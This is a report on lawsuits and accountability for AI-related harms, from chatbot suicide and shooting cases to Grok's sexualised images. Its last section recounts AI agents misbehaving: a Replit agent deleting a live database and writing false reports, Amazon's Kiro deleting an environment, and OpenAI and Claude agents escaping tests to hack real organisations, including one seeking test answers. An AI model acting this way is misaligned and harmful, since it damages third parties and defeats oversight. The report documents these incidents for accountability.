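| OpenAI's argument | Deflection | Ruling in the California cases |
|---|---|---|
| Adam misused ChatGPT | The user misused it | None reported |
| The terms of use required a parent's consent for users under 18 and prohibited use for self-harm | The user misused it; people were warned | None reported |
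| ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times | The system did not cause the harm | None reported |
| Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT | The system did not cause the harm | None reported |
| Section 230, a federal law on online content, bars the claims | None of the seven; a legal immunity | None reported |
| ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply | None of the seven; a dispute over which law applies | None reported |

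These arguments have not yet succeeded or failed. Conway's ruling on products is the closest guide to the last argument, but California judges do not have to follow a federal trial judge in Florida.

Product liability law weakens the misuse argument because manufacturers are generally expected to prepare for misuse they can foresee. A company that forbids people to use its chatbot for self-harm has foreseen that some will try. NHTSA similarly described Tesla drivers' inattention as foreseeable misuse. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

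The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI because they show that a safeguard operated repeatedly, but they also show that ChatGPT detected a danger and then continued the conversation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot judge how the referrals fitted into the conversations. But on the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges.

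### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually cannot sue a social network over what another user posted. To use this defense, OpenAI would have to persuade a court that someone else provided ChatGPT's replies, although its own model generates them. According to National Law Review, this is highly unlikely to work. In a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text generated by AI, but his remark was not a ruling. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's suit dismissed, so Conway did not rule on it.

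The closest comparable case to reach a verdict involved social media. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Meta argued that Section 230 entitled it to win because she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The judge let the $6 million verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. OpenAI can't easily make the same argument, because ChatGPT is the platform and also writes most of the content.

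Free speech may be a stronger defence for OpenAI. Even if ChatGPT has no speech rights, its users have a right to receive information, and developers held liable for every harmful conversation could block ordinary discussions of suicide in novels, history or medicine. The families try to avoid this problem by challenging features such as memory and flattery. An age check is easier to separate from speech than a model's tone, which consists almost entirely of its choice of words. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI's free speech defence is also disputed in a federal suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

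### The evidence on causation

Courts have often treated suicide as a voluntary act, so that someone who committed an earlier wrong is not liable for the death. Exceptions include cases where a hospital or jail had a duty to protect the person. The families therefore need to show both that a chatbot contributed to a death and that its maker should be legally responsible for a decision the user made. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts help OpenAI dispute that ChatGPT contributed to his death. But if he told ChatGPT about them, they may also help his parents argue that OpenAI should be held responsible, because the risk was then easier to foresee.

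ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it said. The families' lawyers say 67.7 million Americans used it each week in 2025. The US suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. However long it is, a list of deaths after chatbot use cannot establish that chatbots raise the risk.

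OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have had nobody else to talk to. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, and 3 percent said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey covered only students who had chosen the app and still used it, so it would have missed any who were harmed and had stopped using it.

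*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial did not measure suicide, which is far too rare for a study of that size to detect.

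A court, however, has to decide about one person, and it has chat logs, which these studies lack. The logs show what the person wrote, how the chatbot answered and sometimes how the person's plans changed from day to day. They are much more detailed than the evidence in the suit over Osbourne's songs, but they can't show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation. Jurors would also have to consider what his family, friends and doctors knew.

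### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In November 2025 seven more claimants sued OpenAI in California, and four of the cases concerned suicides. The claimants alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyers asked the courts to have one judge handle these suits and the Raines' suit. The lawyers also listed the features they considered defective, including a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to prolong conversations.

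OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The Raines had sued more than two months before the seven other claimants, so they presumably had more to lose from a delay. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) describes the objection as coming from a single plaintiffs' lawyer. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy in February, approved coordination for 12 cases. It also paused them, including any further challenge to the complaints, until a new judge took over.

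The coordination order lets the parties share evidence and gives one judge responsibility for common questions, but Mondaq notes that it does not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong. Not every related case is part of the proceeding. That April, a federal judge refused to pause another suit over the same killing, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

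Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, and that whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service". If a court accepted this description, the strict liability claims would end, but the families have also sued for negligence, so National Law Review goes too far in saying that acceptance would be dispositive.

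In 2023, a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but let negligence claims proceed despite objections based on Section 230 and free speech. One of those suits later led to a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google. If Schulman followed the same path, the families would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and what a careful company would have done. Internal safety tests and messages about the release of GPT-4o would then matter even more.

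### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe.

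The states allege that ChatGPT poses several dangers, including failing to discourage suicide, giving bad medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a false impression of safety, for instance by pledging computing power to safety research and not delivering it, and by rating its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. Several claims concern the collection of children's data. OpenAI has replied that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

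The states' suits avoid much of the dispute over causation, because under most consumer protection laws a state can seek penalties for a misleading claim without proving that it led to a particular death. A victim's earlier illness or breach of the terms of use is therefore largely irrelevant. But the states have to identify statements specific enough to be false, and OpenAI can point to the warnings and limitations it published alongside them. The suits also do not replace the families' claims, because penalties normally go to the state.

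None of the nine cases has a reported ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. They are in nine different state courts, so the judges may reach different conclusions about the same advertisements and safety claims. The eight October suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so their number is stronger evidence that the states coordinated than that officials in each state examined the evidence separately.

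### Changes to chatbots and the law

Companies and legislators made several changes soon after a death became public, but they did not always give the death as the reason.

| Date | Filing, hearing or press report | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | *La Libre* reports the Belgian death | Chai adds a crisis message | The death |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; national press coverage follows | Character.AI announces more safeguards for minors | Mentioned alongside condolences for a user's death |
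| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls | Recent cases, none named |
| September 2025 | Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate on the 16th | OpenAI announces age prediction the same day and launches parental controls on the 29th | Teenagers' safety |
| 13 October 2025 | Further families had sued Character Technologies in September | California enacts SB 243 | The bill's author cited Sewell's and Adam's deaths |
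| 29 October 2025 | Senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November | News reports and regulators' questions |
| 13 February 2026 | Judge Murphy had coordinated the California suits ten days earlier | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day |

SB 243 has the clearest link to a case. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced the bill in January 2025, cited Sewell's death, and Garcia campaigned for it. The Raines' suit may have helped it pass but could not have prompted it, because Adam died months after it was introduced. The law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not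 human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

OpenAI's promise of parental controls is also fairly easy to connect with the lawsuits. OpenAI wrote in a blog post that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to share its plans sooner. This explains the timing of the announcement but doesn't show whether engineers were already working on the controls. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can now set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and may receive an alert if it detects signs of acute distress.

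Character.AI made a much larger concession when it decided to end open-ended chats for minors, since most young users came for those chats. By then the company faced several lawsuits, the Senate proposal and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots. It mentioned regulators and the press, but any of these pressures might have been enough to prompt the decision.

A court could not infer an admission of fault from the date OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI had first replaced the model in August 2025, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, and then restored it for paying customers who missed it. Those customers' complaints are some evidence for the families' claim that people became attached to the model. OpenAI attributed the final withdrawal to low use and improvements in newer models, though the lawsuits gave it another reason to stop offering GPT-4o.

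The litigation continued after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the families, described the coordinated cases as concerning that model. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, two months after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and almost seven months after it launched parental controls. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father, Charbel Habib, said the conversations had made his son believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. His father had never worried about his use of ChatGPT, according to Focal News, and parents who see no danger have little reason to turn on the controls.

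## Harm done by another person with the help of AI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit partly by citing terms of use that applied to their son. When someone uses AI to hurt another person, the victim often hasn't agreed to any terms or seen any warning. But the company can blame the user, who intended the harm and may have committed a crime.

### Fake nude images at Westfield High School

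In October 2023, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys at the school had used AI to turn ordinary photos of them into fake nudes. Francesca Mani, who was 14, and her mother Dorota blamed the school as well as the boys. Francesca said staff had called the girls to the office over the intercom but had taken the boys out of class privately. The only punishment her mother knew of was a brief suspension for one boy. Another girl sued a classmate in federal court.

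The developers of "nudify" apps are harder to pursue than a classmate who uses one, because many hide their identities. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind one such app, ClothOff, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands. Even if she wins, she may struggle to collect damages.

The Manis took their complaint to legislators, which fits the finding by Richards and colleagues that deepfakes of unknown origin prompt the strongest demands for new laws. In April 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to produce or share harmful deepfakes. By then, a federal bill was close to passing.

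### What the Take It Down Act asks of platforms

A case in Texas contributed as much to the federal bill. A classmate had made fake nudes of 14-year-old Elliston Berry and shared them on Snapchat. The images stayed up for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

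The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms that host users' posts had until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that do not comply.

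A platform is therefore responsible only for what it does after a complaint, not for the image itself. That duty would have helped Berry, whose main problem with Snapchat was the delay. It would have done less at Westfield if the boys had passed the images around by private message or shown them on their phones. The act does not punish someone who makes an image but never publishes it, or give victims a right to sue. The EFF, a digital rights group, objected that a 48-hour deadline would push platforms to delete lawful images without checking the complaint.

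### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit posted photos with Grok. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

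X blamed the users. In early January it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said turned the creation of unlawful images into a "premium service". On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still often made sexualised images of people, even after being told that the people shown had not consented.

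| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator | Opens an investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation of xAI and two days later demands that it stop |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opens an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
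| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Search X's French offices, as part of an investigation begun in 2025 |

Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks, after X promised more safeguards. The other steps opened or extended investigations without finding that X or xAI had broken the law.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York that January. She alleged that Grok was a defective product and had made sexualised images of her, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that the terms she had accepted as a user required her to sue there. This argument would not work against a victim who had never used X or Grok.

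X's statement compared a user who prompts Grok to one who uploads an illegal picture. The comparison is fair in that both users intend the result, but X's own chatbot created these pictures, whereas an uploader already has one. The restrictions announced on 14 January also weakened X's position by suggesting that the company could have refused such requests from the start.

X's ownership of the tool cannot fully explain the pressure it faced, since ClothOff also makes its own images and faced far less. X was also famous, had offices that investigators could search, and was already subject to British and European online safety laws. The Take It Down Act fit the case less well because it covers nudity and sexual acts, which probably excludes many of the bikini pictures, and because its removal rules are written for platforms that only host what someone else made.

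### The Soelberg killings

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months. According to the complaints, it agreed with him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

The estates of Adams and Soelberg are both suing OpenAI. The executor of Adams's estate sued in a California state court, and Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that brought the case, says it is the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot maker to also name Microsoft. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court three weeks later, so he is the wrongdoer in the first case and the victim in the second. OpenAI can call the killing of Adams an intervening crime, but in the Soelberg estate's case it has to dispute responsibility for a suicide, as it does with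 Adam Raine.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second case because the first was already under way. It also accused the claimants of shopping for a favourable court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused the request on 13 April 2026. He ruled only that both cases could continue, although readers might infer more from the headline of Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

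Seeborg noted that a claim for failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and that the risk to Soelberg may have differed from the risk to his mother. Evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could worsen suicidal thoughts would therefore not prove that the company knew the chatbot could make a user dangerous to others.

Both estates will also have to prove causation. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The federal complaint states that ChatGPT created a delusional world that Soelberg "was more than ready to believe". OpenAI could use this to argue that his illness would have led to violence anyway. The estate could reply that a chatbot should not agree with a user who is obviously delusional.

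### Florida State University and the duty to warn

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and a woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss her suit. It said it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company over the shooting, separate from the state's consumer suit.

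OpenAI's defence relies on an old rule of American law that people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime, even if a phone call would be enough. The main exceptions depend on a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned a patient who told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The psychologist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go, but nobody had warned Tarasoff. Her parents sued, and California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

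A chatbot company could argue that, unlike the psychologist, it has no professional relationship with its users and may never learn whom a user wants to hurt. Claimants can answer that a company that chooses to monitor conversations for violence takes on a duty to do so with reasonable care. If courts accepted this, a company that never monitored conversations might be in a better legal position than one that did.

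Foreseeability means that a reasonable person, knowing what the defendant knew at the time, would have expected this general kind of harm. Without it, a court will rarely find that the defendant had a duty to prevent the harm. It also affects whether a later crime by someone else ends the defendant's liability. Suppose a landlord never fixes a broken front-door lock and an intruder attacks a tenant. The intruder committed the crime, but the lock was there to keep intruders out, so the landlord may still be liable. If tenants had already reported two break-ins, he would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

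Even if OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone, that would not defeat every claim over the Florida shooting. The claimant alleges that OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT, encouraged the gunman. If she can prove this, she may not need to show that OpenAI should have warned anyone. But she would still have to show that OpenAI should have expected ChatGPT to contribute to such a crime.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

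On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, so it could not say that it had never noticed her.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who considered a ban and a referral to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After police released the killer's name, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system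 for catching banned users had missed. It gave that account to the police.

The letter does not mention any disagreement among the staff. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, which represents many of the victims, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that describes one. According to the newspaper, about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

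*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty lawsuits filed on 2 September 2026. The claimants say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of public relations and policy, or someone under him overruled the investigators, and that Sam Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the claimant believes but cannot yet prove.

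Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision, and said that public relations had played no part. He has not said in his published denials whether the investigators recommended a referral, which matters more than Lehane's role. If they all thought the account fell short of the threshold, OpenAI made a judgement that turned out badly. If they recommended a referral and a manager refused, the claimants can argue that the company recognised the danger and accepted it anyway, which would also support their request for punitive damages.

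### How OpenAI's rules on contacting the police changed

| Date | OpenAI's stated rule or decision |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Bans Van Rootselaar but sees no "credible and imminent planning" to refer |
| August 2025 | "May refer" a case to police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others |
| February 2026 | A user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack; OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June |
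| April 2026 | "We notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

The August wording comes from OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, and the April wording from OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. The company replaced "may refer" with a firmer commitment but kept the word "imminent". An attack eight months away was not imminent in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI can defend its original decision under the rule it had. For the same reason, the published rule does not explain why the company would refer the account today. The more flexible criteria O'Leary describes seem to matter more, but outsiders cannot see how reviewers apply them.

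O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had been changing its referral protocol for several months, which suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting. Federal courts usually do not let claimants use a precaution taken after an injury to prove negligence, but they may be more willing to allow evidence of one taken beforehand. If the looser criteria were already in force, the families can ask why OpenAI did not apply them to accounts it had recently banned for violence.

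In 2025 the company faced the opposite criticism. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that people were "incensed" to learn that it scanned conversations and might report users to the police. A broader reporting rule can harm people who pose no threat. Suppose 1,000 users write things as alarming as Van Rootselaar did and one of them later attacks someone. A company that reports them all sends the police to 999 people who would have hurt nobody, and Taki Allen's experience at Kenwood High School shows what a mistaken alert can lead to. A jury that knows how Van Rootselaar's case ended may find it hard to imagine those 999 people.

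### What an internal warning changes in court

The Tumbler Ridge record weakens the defence that OpenAI used over the Florida shooting. OpenAI had a file on a particular user whom its own system had flagged for gun violence, which makes the danger easier to foresee than if it had known only that a few of its many users would be violent. The file also makes it harder to treat the Tumbler Ridge shooting as an unrelated crime that ended OpenAI's responsibility, because the review existed to catch violence by users.

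The file alone does not establish a duty to call the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, argues that Parliament never set clear rules for what AI companies must do when they detect dangerous behaviour. The file also does not prove that a call would have saved anyone. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The RCMP, the national police force, had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which it later returned. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to act on what they knew, but OpenAI can argue that the police already had warnings of their own.

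In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee writes that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. Unlike the families, the province is also trying to recover public costs, such as the cost of replacing the school.

### Apology, mediation and the choice of court

Altman apologised to the town in a letter dated 23 April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Newton, *OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community*). The apology went further than most of the corporate statements that Richards and colleagues found because it named the specific failure, but it did not concede that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert law enforcement.

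The apology did not lead to a settlement. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation and blamed it for the 30 new suits, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Kwon said the company would continue to engage in good faith.

OpenAI has since asked the federal court in California to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the case involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". The argument is reasonable, since many of the witnesses and records are in British Columbia. In making it, OpenAI also lists almost everyone else who might share the blame. The claimants can reply that OpenAI decided not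 to call the police, and that the people and documents that would explain that decision are more likely to be in California.

The choice of court could determine who gets paid. The families' lawyers told Barrie 360 that in British Columbia the estates of the murdered children could not claim damages from OpenAI, and that most of their relatives would recover nothing. A 2006 provincial law also prevents claimants from using an apology as proof of fault, so Altman's letter might help their case less there. If OpenAI wins this motion, it could avoid paying most of the damages for the children's deaths without any court deciding whether it should have called the police.

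The claimants want OpenAI's internal documents about that decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked the company in February for its policies and for details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not comply, according to the commissioner's office. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

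## AI agents that destroy data or break into systems, 2025 to 2026

At Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI could point to a person who meant to kill, but an AI agent can do serious damage that nobody intended. Agents carry out a task in many steps, for instance by writing and running computer commands, often without a person approving each step. When an agent destroys data or breaks into a system, its developer can blame whoever gave it access, a supplier or the agent itself.

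### Replit apologises, Amazon blames user error

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying to build software with an agent from Replit, an American coding company. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. When asked about it, the agent produced an apology for "a catastrophic failure on my part", and the headline repeated the phrase. According to it-daily's *Thousands of data records deleted*, Lemkin also complained that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 people and written false reports. He eventually recovered his data.

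The agent's apology is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can generate a fluent confession whether or not it matches the cause. Replit did not use the apology to excuse itself. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Within days, Replit began separating the databases that agents use for development from the ones that customers rely on, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Masad changed the product to depend less on users keeping an experimental agent away from live data, rather than asking why Lemkin had not done so.

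An Amazon spokesperson, by contrast, blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI for a December 2025 outage, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. A tool that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending had failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Amazon's engineers had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. Such changes normally need approval from two people, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), but Kiro had inherited its operator's broad permissions.

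The two accounts are compatible, since the outage required both the excessive permissions and the decision to delete. Amazon reasonably argues that a person with the same access could have done the same damage with an ordinary tool. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* (2026) quotes Amazon's further claim that AI was involved only by "coincidence", which is harder to accept if Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, a sensible precaution against mistakes by either people or AI agents.

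Amazon blamed user error, but the user was its own employee, so the company was still responsible. Blaming the user mainly protected Kiro, which Amazon sells to others. If a customer's engineer made the same mistake, calling it "user error" would make the customer responsible for the loss instead of Amazon. Amazon had already pointed out in its statement that users decide what Kiro may do and that, by default, Kiro asks before acting.

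Public accounts of the outage also conflict. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), another AI-written entry in its monitor, counts at least two outages and treats the agent's actions as central. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) says Amazon called the report of a second outage "entirely false".

### A German website in May 2026

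In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored their instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The site was apparently DseWiki, which California later listed among OpenAI's earlier incidents. Unlike Lemkin and Amazon, its owners had not chosen to use an agent. They had set no permissions and accepted no terms, so OpenAI had no user to blame.

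The press did not report the incident until September, after OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said this was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost", but did not say who had lost control.

### OpenAI's two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but did not identify the system's developer. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards to test how well its models could hack, and the agents had left the test environment to look for the test's answers in Hugging Face's systems.

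OpenAI's first statement mostly described what the models had done, calling them "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. News coverage went further, as in Fatimah's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. "Went rogue" suggests that the model defied the company, as an employee might, although OpenAI had told the models to practise hacking and had chosen which safeguards to leave out.

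Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a much fuller account of the company's own part. The company admitted that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission, and that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". Managers who dealt with a related problem in early July had not understood how serious those signs were. OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is somewhat generous, because the company had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, but it still suggests that people could have stopped the agents.

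OpenAI paused some training of models it planned to release. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. It also clarified who can stop a run. It expects staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

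Accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI wrote that its own security alert led it to the agents on 19 July, and that it connected them to the break-in the next day and notified Hugging Face. But *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the state's complaint as alleging that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If the allegation is right, OpenAI can take less credit for finding the problem.

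### Anthropic and its testing partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The worst case exposed several hundred rows of a company's live data.

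Two of the victims had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its findings, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. Without the review, these organisations might never have known that anyone was to blame.

Anthropic attributed the incidents to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which ran the tests with it. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in the spirit of a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for causes instead of culprits. Anthropic thus accepted the job of preventing a repeat without admitting legal fault, while still attributing the incidents partly to Irregular.

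Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. That is plausible for much of what happened, because the models had good reason to think their targets were simulated. It fits one case less well, because the oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while the newest stopped when it realised its target was real.

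Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review turned up the first suspicious runs. In a later simulated repeat, it found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but still at "concerning rates". It promised to monitor its tests more closely and to check the companies that help run them more strictly.

### Lawsuits and the European Commission

On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face itself has not sued, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

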